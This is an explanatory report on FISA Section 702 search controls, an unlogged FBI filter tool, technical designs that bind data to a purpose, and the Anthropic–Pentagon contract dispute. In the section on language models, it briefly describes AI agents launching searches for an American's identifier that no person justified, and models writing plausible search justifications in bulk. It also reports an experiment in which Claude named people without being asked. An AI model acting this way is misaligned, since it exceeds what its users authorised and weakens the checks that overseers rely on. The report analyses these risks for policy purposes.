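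Attorney General William Barr ordered the creation of the FBI's internal audit office in 2020, and the office built useful tools for tracking searches almost as they happened. But it consistently had more than a dozen unfilled posts, and in March 2025 its staff learned that it would become part of another division. Its head resigned the next month. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department's lawyers keep reviewing every search about an American, partly because the internal office lacked the staff and expertise to review the searches alone.

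### The filter that nobody counted

In August 2024, four months into the period under review, the National Security Division learned that the FBI's search system had an "advanced filter function". According to Just Security, an agent who had opened the messages of particular foreign targets could use it to see a list of people in contact with those targets, choose someone and read that person's communications.

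In the Karachi example, an agent who typed the cousin's address into the search box would need a written reason and a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. The software would record the search, and the Justice Department would audit it. An agent who opened the target's messages and picked the cousin from the list of contacts could read the same correspondence with none of these steps.

Choosing the cousin from a filter's list is a query under the law, which defines a query by whether someone uses a term to retrieve messages. The FBI had some reason to see filtering differently from searching, because an agent may already read everything a target sends and receives, including the cousin's replies. The filter might therefore look like a way to sort messages the agent could already open. But it makes a practical difference, because an agent who would never scroll through 40,000 messages to find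 one American can now find that person with a click.

The Justice Department told the FISA Court about the tool, then took several months to decide whether its use amounted to querying. The tool stayed in operation until early 2025. The court discussed it in a March 18, 2025 opinion, which the government published that September, more than a year after the discovery. According to Just Security, the division told the court that it "does not presently have access to historical data" that would show whether the searches were proper.

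The audits therefore could not be repeated. Nobody knows how often agents used the filter, whom they chose from the lists or why. Even a tamper-proof log would not have helped, because the software never logged these searches. The gap affects the published count for at least 2024, so the FBI's figure of 5,518 searches that year is a minimum.

The inspector general's report covers the filter and classifies its results as queries that the FBI did not track. The favorable conclusion is based on violations the auditors could see, but for part of the year under review they could not see these searches. Agents who used the ordinary search box may have followed the rules much better than before, while others, perhaps without bad intent, used a feature to which nobody had applied the rules.

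### A ruling still under seal

An unpublished FISA Court opinion from March 2026 concerns a similar problem, according to the Brennan Center, citing reports in The New York Times and The Washington Post. The FBI had reportedly been using another filtering tool without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires, this time apparently with the Justice Department's agreement. The NSA and the CIA were reportedly using similar tools.

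An October WIRED report, summarised by the website VPNLab.io in *Senators* (2026), gives a matching account. The court objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons or records.

The Brennan Center concludes that the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete and that abuses are probably going undetected. The first conclusion follows if the press accounts are right. The second is a reasonable worry, but there is no public evidence for or against it. The center wants Congress to require warrants, and it had not seen the ruling that its briefing describes.

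Releasing the opinion would settle much of this, but the government has not done so. The American Prospect (2026) reported in May that a Senate committee's request had set a 15-day target for releasing it before the renewal debate. Senator Tom Cotton blocked an attempt to write the release into a short extension of the law. After the government missed the September deadline, Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff gave the director of national intelligence and the attorney general until November 6 to explain the delay and name the officials responsible. On November 24, EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act.

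The delay matters because when a court corrects an agency in secret, Congress and the public cannot judge whether the correction worked. Opponents of a warrant rule argue that the 2024 law's internal controls are working, and this ruling reportedly tests those controls.

### Whether a search needs a warrant

Courts disagree about whether these queries count as searches under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that looking up an American in Section 702 data is a separate Fourth Amendment event that must be reasonable even when the original collection was lawful. The judges compared it to looking through a phone that police lawfully seized during an arrest, which generally still requires a warrant. They were also troubled by the amount of stored data and the time that can pass between collecting a message and reading it.

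The case went back to a lower court, which ruled in January 2025 that such searches ordinarily require a warrant, according to EFF's *Decoding 702*. The agencies have continued to search without warrants.

The FISA Court disagrees, holding in its 2024 opinion that a search for an American is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The court judged the program as a whole and found that the rules on targeting, deleting and searching protect Americans well enough, given the government's strong interest in national security.

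*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the Texas Law Review, sides with the FISA Court. It argues that a phone holds almost everything about its owner's life, while Section 702 data holds only what an American exchanged with a foreign intelligence target. That reasoning works reasonably well for an American who corresponded with a target, but much less well for data that the NSA copies while hackers are stealing it, such as the records of hospital patients who never wrote to a target.

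In 2024 the House came within one vote of requiring a warrant or a similar court order. The government had argued that the courts could not handle hundreds of thousands of applications. Just Security points out that this argument is much weaker if the FBI now makes only a few thousand searches. Most of the proposals would let agents check first whether the data contains anything about the person, and they would need an order only when it does. At the 2025 rate, they would file around 2,100 applications a year. Just Security adds that a warrant rule could end the reported audit fatigue, because a judge would refuse a weak application and nobody would be disciplined for making it.

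Hacking victims are the difficult case for a warrant rule. A judge normally issues a warrant on evidence of wrongdoing or of work for a foreign power, and the staff of a hacked water utility have done neither. Asking every potential victim for consent would take time and might tip off hackers who are reading the utility's email. The proposals include exceptions for legitimate security needs. An exception for warning victims makes sense, but it would need to bar the FBI from using what it finds against the victim. Otherwise, the FBI could easily avoid the warrant requirement by calling someone a possible victim.

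Under a warrant rule, the agencies could still search for foreigners, such as German or Indian users, without going to a judge.

### Whether a question to a language model is a query

The FBI did not apply the rules to the filter because it did not regard using the filter as a search. AI tools also raise the question of what counts as a search, since an analyst can ask a model about the data in ordinary language or have software sort the messages before anyone asks a question.

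The statute defines a query as using "one or more terms" to retrieve stored messages or data about them. In 2023 the NSA added an exclusion to its own rules for "processing", meaning a machine's work in identifying, labeling and organising the data. An action does not count as processing if it shows information to a person, or if the computer itself uses the information for intelligence work. The FISA Court approved the change, reasoning that privacy is at stake when someone or something inspects or uses messages, and that a computer preparing them for later searches neither inspects nor uses them.

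The court considered two classified systems on this basis. An NSA system automatically builds smaller datasets from a larger one, and analysts still have to submit a proper query to see their contents. A CIA tool, approved in 2024, analyses messages as they arrive. Analysts must choose to use it, and it returns only information related to their search terms. The court saw little intrusion in either system and thought such processing could even protect privacy, because the smaller NSA datasets were less likely to contain Americans' information.

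The technical details remain secret, but the Texas Law Review note infers that the tools resemble a search engine built on a language model. In such an engine, the model turns each message and the analyst's question into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the engine finds the messages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search for "money trouble" can turn up a message about unpaid rent that contains neither word.

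The note proposes "human observability" as the test. It argues that a computer sorting messages internally has revealed nothing, so the law should step in when the results become visible outside the system, even if nobody reads them. The FISA Court gave the example of an algorithm that puts an American on a no-fly list without human involvement, an effect the traveler would certainly notice.

Germany's Constitutional Court set the threshold at an earlier stage, holding in 2023 that automated analysis is itself an intrusion. Under the American approach, software could label every message in the database that mentions a protest, and this might count only as processing until an analyst asked for the labeled messages. By then the most revealing analysis would be finished, and one short query could collect the results.

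If an analyst asks an AI model what a target has been discussing and the model answers from stored messages, that is a query under the FISA Court's reasoning, because it retrieves information for a person to read. The analyst therefore needs a foreign intelligence purpose and specific facts before asking.

It is much less clear whether the question counts as a US-person query, which at the FBI triggers the approval and the audit. An agent might ask, "Who has been helping this target?" without giving any American's name or number. The model could read the target's messages and answer that a cousin in Ohio sent money twice. The agent would then know as much about the cousin as a search for the cousin's address would have shown. The rules apply to search terms that identify or relate to an American, and here the American appears only in the answer. The two approved systems prepared data for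 searching, so those rulings do not settle whether such a question is a US-person query.

AI agents complicate this further because they may run many searches to answer one question. After finding the cousin's name in the first results, an agent could search for it across every other target's messages. That second search uses an American's identifier, but the agent chose it and no person gave a reason beforehand. The note argues that current AI cannot give the required reason in advance, since it would have to look at the protected data to find one. On this reading, a person must start and justify every query, so the software would have to stop and ask before searching for the cousin.

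Requiring a written reason for each search may also protect less when a model can write it. Part of the rule's effect comes from the effort it takes, which FBI staff have complained about. A model could draft a plausible justification from the case file in seconds, even for millions of searches. Supervisors and auditors would then have to judge, with no more time than they have now, whether the facts were true and whether the agent had relied on them.

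One solution would be to apply the rules to what the software returns as well as to what the user types. The system would record a US-person query whenever it singled out an American's messages, whether the agent typed a name, clicked on a list of contacts or asked a model a question. That would have covered the filter found in 2024. It would also produce some false alarms, because the software often cannot tell whether an email address belongs to an American, and these would add to the paperwork agents already complain about. The FBI accepted similar overcounting when it counted a whole batch as searches about Americans because of a single term.

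## Technical systems that tie data to a purpose

The FBI's search rules worked only where its software applied them, and the unlogged filter tools did not apply them. Computer scientists have spent more than two decades trying to build purpose limits into the systems that hold the data, so that a forbidden use fails or at least leaves evidence. The designs differ mainly in whom they restrain. Some restrain an analyst but not the analyst's employer, while others aim to restrain the police or the owner of the computers.

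### Labels on the data

Ordinary access control determines who may open a file. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, proposed that a database should also check whether the data may be used for the requested purpose. A privacy officer arranges purposes in a tree, from general to specific, and gives each piece of data a label listing its allowed and prohibited purposes. A label can cover a whole table, a column, a row or a single cell. Each request includes a purpose, which the software compares with the label.

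Allowing a purpose also allows every purpose beneath it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits every purpose beneath it and every broader purpose above it, because the broader ones would include the forbidden one. If a purpose is both allowed and prohibited, the prohibition takes precedence.

Suppose the university in the earlier example applies this to its log of which devices contacted which sites. Its tree of purposes has a "network defense" branch and a separate "police requests" branch. Under network defense are three narrower purposes, which are finding infected devices, tracing an intrusion and investigating insider threats. The label on the column of site names allows network defense but prohibits insider threat investigations.

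| Stated purpose | Falls under an allowed purpose | Hits the prohibition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding infected devices | Yes | No | Released |
| Insider threats | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Network defense | Yes | Yes, because it includes insider threats | Refused |
| Police requests | No | No | Refused |

The third line is the most useful because an analyst must cite a narrower purpose than "network defense" to get the data. This makes it harder to stretch a broad label in the way Fidler describes for "cybersecurity".

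Suppose a member of the security team wants to know who looked at the site for Saturday's march. They enter "tracing an intrusion" as their purpose and ask for every device that contacted saturday-march.example. The software returns laptops 114 and 322 because that purpose is allowed. It checks the stated purpose against the data's label but does not test whether the statement is true.

Researchers have looked for ways to test whether data is used for its stated purpose. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) distinguishes checking whether a user may act on data for a stated purpose, which it treats as relatively easy, from checking whether the user's work can achieve that purpose. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) reviews work since 2005, including a 2012 method that uses a mathematical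 model of planning to judge whether a series of actions fits a purpose.

Such a test would flag the search for the march as suspicious, because someone tracing an intrusion normally starts from an infected machine. But attackers sometimes plant malware on a site that their targets visit. A defender who suspects this needs the same list of visitors, so the query alone cannot show whether a search is honest or a pretext.

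Tying purposes to jobs means fewer people can convincingly lie about why they want data, since a billing clerk has no reason to trace an intrusion. If the system logs the stated purpose, an auditor can also check it against the case file, as with the written reasons the FBI now requires. The labels are probably most effective against careless people rather than dishonest ones, because the system refuses requests to reuse data for convenience.

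The system does not protect against the people who run it. The privacy officer can rewrite the labels, and an administrator with direct access to the stored files may be able to bypass the check.

### Labels that follow the data

Byun and colleagues chose not to address where data goes after a permitted request. An analyst could lawfully open the column of site names and save the results in a new, unlabeled table that anyone could search. In a large company, programs copy and combine tables all day, so a label that stays only on the original protects very little.

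Meta (2024) described a system called Policy Zones, which requires any data derived from a labeled source to carry restrictions at least as strict as the source's. The company had relied on checks written into individual programs and on storing data for different purposes separately. Both approaches required constant audits, because every new program could create another way for data to leave a protected table.

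The version for Meta's data warehouse checks each job before it runs (Meta, 2025). One program reads the query and identifies its source tables and where the results will go. A second program checks whether the labels on the source tables and the destination are compatible, given the job's purpose. If they are, it issues a cryptographically signed token, which the service guarding the tables checks before releasing any data.

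In the university example, an analyst might write a job that counts each device's visits to each site and saves the counts in a new table. The job runs only if the new table has the same label as the log. If a researcher in student services later tries to use those counts to study attendance, the system refuses the request, even though the researcher never accessed the original log.

The label can also carry over from data to an AI model. Meta trains spam filters on information about messages, such as delivery times, but not on their content. The training job inherits the data's label and passes it to the finished model, so the same restriction applies to an engineer who wants to use the model for another purpose. The check covers which data goes into the training job and where the model goes, but not what the model has learned.

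Meta says Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and examines tens of millions of data flows a day. Early versions of the checks used too much computing power for its busiest systems. The company later made them ten times more efficient, although this relative figure does not show how much computing power they use now. Putting one complex requirement into effect can also take hundreds or thousands of engineers.

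The system also needs exceptions. If every table that touched labeled data kept the label, most of the warehouse would soon be restricted, including harmless totals such as weekly counts of infected laptops. Meta therefore lets engineers drop the label in approved cases, for instance after an expert review. While it introduces a new label, it suspends enforcement for flows that would otherwise break and tracks them until engineers fix them. Engineers can also override the labels that the system infers for AI training. Some programs are too hard to analyse, so Meta still keeps their data in separate stores.

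Each exception has a practical reason, but each could also let a forbidden use through. Meta restricts who may create, attach and remove labels, which helps against an engineer acting alone. The public evidence for how well this works comes from Meta itself.

Policy Zones can limit how Meta's engineers use data across millions of datasets, but the company can also lift those limits. A central configuration lists the purposes each label allows. If Meta added a purpose there, every dataset with that label could become available for it, and users would see no change in the app.

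### Public records of secret orders

Police requests for data held by technology companies are hard for outsiders to check because American judges often seal the orders and forbid the companies to tell the user. Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement in 2016, covering 57,392 accounts, and the public knows this only because Google chose to publish the figures. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, proposed that courts attach a public cover sheet to each sealed order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a cryptographic version that discloses less about each order and can prove more about how it was handled.

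The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The judge's computer combines the text of the order with a long random number and puts both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short fingerprint. The court publishes only the fingerprint. The random number prevents a suspect from calculating the fingerprint of an order naming their own email address and looking for a match. When the court later releases the order and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody has altered the text.

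The process has four steps:

1. The judge posts the fingerprint of the order and the date on which its seal expires.
2. The agency posts a fingerprint of its request to the company. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the request matches a judge's order without revealing either one.
3. The company posts a fingerprint of the data it handed over, with a proof that the data matches the request.
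4. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open the order.

All of this goes on a public ledger that allows additions but no changes. A common way to make such a log tamper-evident is to include each entry's fingerprint in the next one. If someone alters entry 40, it no longer matches the fingerprint in entry 41, and repairing entry 41 breaks entry 42. To hide the change, the forger would have to rewrite every later entry, and anyone who had saved an earlier copy could prove the tampering. The method is much weaker if a single office keeps the log and nobody else holds a copy. Frankle and colleagues suggest that the ledger could be run by several courts together or by one trusted body.

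They cite a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their design, no judge would have posted a fingerprint matching the forged order, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof, and the public could have seen the gap.

The overhead is small for a court system. Each proof takes up 287 bytes, and checking the simpler kinds takes a few milliseconds. An agency can also hide which order it relied on by proving that its request matches one of the last 1,000 orders. Checking that proof takes up to 338 milliseconds, and creating it can take a couple of minutes.

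Courts could also publish national totals without showing each other their own figures. A judge who had issued seven orders would send a random-looking number to each of twelve appeals courts, chosen so that the twelve add up to seven. The appeals courts would then jointly add up the numbers from all the judges. In a simulation with 1,000 judges, about the size of the federal judiciary, this took the appeals courts less than 20 seconds.

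Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to log what they actually did. If an agency posts one request and sends the company another, the company can report it, and the agency can report a company that posts nothing. If the two work together, they can keep the exchange off the ledger. In that case, the researchers rely on the trial judge, who can demand the records when prosecutors present the data as evidence.

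That last safeguard would be much weaker for intelligence work, which rarely reaches a trial. The researchers still propose their design for the FISA Court too, because the court has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies comply with its orders. Proofs would let the court check more than it can now, but only for the actions the agencies chose to post. MIT News reported in 2018 that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges.

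### Finding one phone among 150,000

The FBI once solved a series of bank robberies by collecting records of the phones near three of the banks at the time of the robberies. The records covered about 150,000 users, and only one phone appeared in all three places. The FBI arrested its owner, one of the High Country Bandits, but it had also collected the phone numbers of all the other users, who had no connection to the crime. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014), in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, showed how to find the one phone while keeping the other numbers encrypted.

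The method uses locks that can go on and come off in any order. In a small invented example, three agencies have the secret numbers 3, 7 and 11. To lock a phone number, an agency raises it to the power of its secret number, divides the result by 101 and keeps the remainder. For phone number 58, the first agency gets 58³ = 195,112, which leaves a remainder of 81. The second agency turns 81 into 68, and the third turns 68 into 97. The final result is 97 whatever order the agencies work in.

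| Robbery | Phones nearby | After all three locks |
|---|---|---|
| First bank | 35, 47, 58 | 53, 76, 97 |
| Second bank | 29, 58, 71 | 89, 97, 79 |
| Third bank | 40, 47, 58 | 55, 76, 97 |

The agencies compare only the last column. The code 97 appears in all three rows, so each agency removes its lock from that code and they recover phone 58. They can also see that the phone with code 76 was near two of the banks, but not that it was phone 47.

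In this small version, the first agency would see the unencrypted phone numbers. The real protocol prevents this by starting with records already encrypted under all three agencies' keys. This encryption is randomized, so two copies of the same number look different. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds a lock of the kind shown above. The real keys are also far too large to guess. If the overlap is much larger than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can open the codes until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant and start again.

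In *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) cut the original program's running time on 150,000 records from 116.2 minutes to 10.5 minutes by processing many records at once.

They also built an encrypted version of contact chaining, in which investigators start with a suspect and find the people the suspect has called, then the people those people have called. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 people. The warrant sets the number of steps and a maximum number of contacts per phone, so that a popular pizza restaurant doesn't link the suspect to its other customers. The agencies receive only encrypted phone numbers, which they can compare with another list.

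In a test on data from a Slovak social network, a search that returned 27,338 encrypted numbers took 110 seconds. Telecommunications companies spent an average of 58 milliseconds of processor time on each number. For the largest reported search, with 149,535 numbers, this came to about 2.4 hours of processor time, which machines running in parallel completed in 10.4 minutes. Without encryption, the companies' work never took more than ten seconds of processor time. The privacy protection therefore accounts for nearly all the processor time, but the total is small compared with a criminal investigation that lasts for days.

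Network defenders could use the same method. Three hospitals hit by the same malware could compare the internet addresses that contacted them beforehand and reveal only the ones they had in common. The method would not help them find a new kind of attack on a single network, because that requires knowing what everyone's normal traffic looks like.

The protocol limits how many people an investigation exposes, but it works equally well on any lists. Agencies could compare the visitors to three protest sites and learn the names of only the most committed protesters. The requirement that all the agencies agree on a warrant prevents this, so the protection depends on at least one agency being willing to refuse. Segal and colleagues suggest three agencies, one for each branch of government, and concede that if all of them collude, the public is no better off than it is today.

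### Releasing data only to an approved program

Purpose labels depend on what a user says, and attested computing avoids this by approving a program instead. Many modern processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. The processor takes a fingerprint of the program when it starts and signs it with a key built into the chip. This signed fingerprint, called an attestation, is cryptographic proof that the computer is running a particular, unmodified program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one chipmaker's version, explains that without attestation the computer's operator could alter the code, swap in a different program or skip the encryption while claiming otherwise.

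The university could encrypt its log and give the key to its privacy office. The security team writes a program that looks for devices contacting a rare site at regular intervals and returns only those devices. The privacy office reads the code, approves it and records its fingerprint. Each time the program starts, the chip reports the program's fingerprint to the office's server, which sends the key if the fingerprint matches the approved one. The program reads the whole log and returns laptop-114. If an analyst adds a line to list everyone who visited the march site, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key.

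The technique now covers the chips that run large AI models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the model's weights, the user's questions and the answers stay protected in the processor, in the graphics chip and on the links between them. The graphics chip releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. A hospital could therefore send its logs to a security company's model without letting the company's staff or cloud provider read them. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) addresses cases like this, in which both sides have confidential information and neither trusts the other.

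Attestation adds little delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured the full check of both the processor and the graphics chip at about 1.18 seconds, of which the system's own software accounted for only 0.015 seconds. The verification software did not yet fully support the graphics chip, an Nvidia H200, so the test checked only the measurements that software could recognise.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to AI systems that assess funding applications, notes that the strength of the proof depends on the hardware maker and on an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints. A match also does not prove that the program behaves well. The university's privacy office can read the beacon-finding code to check this, but a company selling a secret security tool will not show its customers the source.

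*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes a way for customers to confirm that the tool they are using passed a set of tests, without seeing its source code. One sealed program builds the tool from the source code and records the fingerprints of both. Another runs automated tests on the same source code, including AI code audits, and signs the results. This assures customers only of what the tests check, and a test for security holes would not reveal that a tool can also list the visitors to a protest site.

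Language models make this problem harder. The beacon-finding program does one thing, so approving it approves one purpose. A program that lets an analyst question a language model about the log has the same fingerprint whether the analyst asks about malware or about the march. The limits then have to be built into the program around the model, for example as fixed instructions and restricted answers. A developer's misuse filters could run there too, and a customer who removed them would change the fingerprint and lose access to the data.

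*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a system for AI agents in engineering that first establishes what a calculation is for and where it may run, then restricts what comes out. In its example, an agent may use a material's confidential properties to simulate heat and flow but may report only results such as the maximum temperature or the drop in pressure. The system also records each decision to release a result.

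For the university, the equivalent would be an agent that reads every line of the log but returns only a device code and the time between that device's connections. This would work well for known kinds of attack. But defenders want language models partly to catch unfamiliar attacks, where they can't say in advance what a useful answer looks like, and each time they permit a wider range of answers, the agent can reveal more about ordinary users.

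### Who can change the policy

Each design has someone who can change its rules or get around them.

| Design | What it enforces | Whom it restrains | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose labels | The stated purpose fits the label | Careless staff and people in the wrong job | Privacy officers and database administrators |
| Policy Zones | Copies and models keep the label | Individual engineers | The company |
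| Public commitments | A secret request matches a judge's order | Police or companies acting alone | An agency and a company that both stay silent |
| Encrypted intersection | Agencies decrypt only the overlap | Any single agency | All the agencies together |
| Attested computing | Only an approved program gets the data | Analysts and the computer's owner | Whoever approves programs, or the chipmaker |

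*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of this limit. It was written by the builders of a Chinese national scheme, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that ties AI agents to verified people. A shop or bank dealing with an agent can confirm that it is tied to a real person without learning who. Two government bodies each hold only half of the link between person and agent. The Ministry of Public Security can match a reference number to a person, and the State Information Center can match the same number to that person's agents.

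To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority has to obtain the reference number from the center and then take it to the ministry. A thief or curious official with access to only one database would get only part of the information needed to identify someone. But He and colleagues write that the control on these requests is "policy-conditional, not technically enforced". Software does not block improper requests, and the Chinese state can compel both bodies to comply. They say the design changes the effort, procedure and traceability of identifying someone, but not whether the state can do it.

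He and colleagues name function creep as one of the remaining risks and say that no change to the protocol could prevent it. Officials might begin by tracing agents only for serious crimes and later do so for administrative offences, civil disputes or routine surveillance. A stronger version of the protocol could require several parties to combine cryptographic keys for every trace. He and colleagues accept that this would resist abuse better, but they point out that the state would in practice still appoint the parties.

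Splitting the data also made the system harder to audit. Each body can log its own step, but nobody can join the two logs to see who was identified, because that would require both halves of the link. The paper therefore recommends an independent body with the power to compare the logs, expiry dates for tracing powers, and published totals. The system has none of these safeguards, and the person identified receives no notice.

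Involving other organisations could make policy changes easier to see. The university could publish the fingerprint of every approved program on a tamper-evident log, with copies held by the student union. It could also require a second organisation's key before any new program received data. The fingerprint of a program that listed visitors to a website would then appear on the log before the program ran. If the code were public too, students could find out what it did and object in time.

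A government that can give orders to both the university and the key holder could still force the program through, and a log would only show that it had done so. He and colleagues likewise consider their own scheme defensible only where something credibly constrains the authority that can trace people, and they leave open whether China meets that condition.

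## Contract terms against surveillance: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and their government customers

A developer that sells an AI model to a government can write limits on surveillance into the contract. Such limits require no new law or special hardware, but they last only as long as the customer accepts them. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to drop a ban on mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and the Trump administration tried to cut it off from federal and defense work. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

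### What the first contract allowed

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the use of weapons that kill without human involvement.

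For two years the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which had also bought access to Team Cymru's flow records, vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed the company to a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which left little room for an exception.

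Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the bans. Congress created the supply chain label in 2010 for cases where an adversary might sabotage military systems. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military needed it.

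Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon switched suppliers. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3. He relied on a four-page memo that described Claude as "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memo. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

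### The reasons on each side

Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an experiment by Ko and colleagues, Claude 4.5 often named a person without being asked to identify anyone, which gives that warning some support. The company objected to autonomous weapons because it did not think Claude was reliable enough yet to make such decisions safely.

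In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which the ban forbade, and noted that it was illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The department objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

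No commander would want to depend on such a call, which was the Pentagon's most practical complaint. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the two bans. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, also warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a customer who distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it.

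### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had relied on two different supply chain laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled on August 27 that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could access models already running on military systems, but argued that it might poison a future version. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's continuing talks about Mythos, Anthropic's newer model for cyber defense, which the NSA had reportedly begun to use.

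The federal appeals court in Washington refused on April 8 to suspend the second designation. The judges compared financial harm to "a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

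The courts disagree about why the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Lin thought it was punishing the company for airing the dispute in public, since the private negotiations had stayed respectful and almost produced a deal. In the April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the appeals judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract. If they are right, a supplier takes a legal risk by insisting on such limits, even if it never criticises the government in public.

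On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

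For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. The California ruling protects Anthropic's business with several other agencies and its ordinary dealings with defense contractors, although the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Lin also said the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Even if Anthropic wins completely, companies could refuse surveillance work without being blacklisted, but the Pentagon could still buy a model sold without the surveillance ban.

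### What the other companies accepted

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Just Security reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer saw no need for further restrictions, because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans.

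A clause that permits any lawful use changes in scope whenever the law changes or government lawyers reinterpret it. In 2012, the Justice Department extended Section 702 to cyber signatures through secret memos. A supplier bound by such a clause would have had no grounds to object and would not have known about the change. The wording of a specific ban stays the same until both sides agree to amend it, although they may still argue about what it covers.

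OpenAI says it also obtained specific bans. *Why Bother "Querying" FISA Databases When You Can "Prompt" Instead?* (2026), by the civil liberties group Restore the Fourth, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the February deal's "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance" and its requirement of human responsibility for the use of force. Critics asked what the surveillance prohibitions covered, and within days Altman announced extra wording. He said it ruled out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, and that the NSA and other intelligence agencies would need a further contract change before using the service.

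That wording is stronger than the general phrase, but the word "deliberate" limits it considerably, because an analyst who receives a name without asking for one has not set out to track anyone. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

### What "domestic surveillance" leaves out

In their dispute, Anthropic and the Pentagon could both say they opposed mass surveillance of Americans, because they defined the term differently. The table compares the Pentagon's view with the position press reports attribute to Anthropic.

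| Use of the model | Pentagon's view | Anthropic's reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans that the law already forbids | Illegal, so no contract ban needed | Barred |
| Analysing Americans' location and browsing records bought from companies | Lawful, and not domestic surveillance | Refused |
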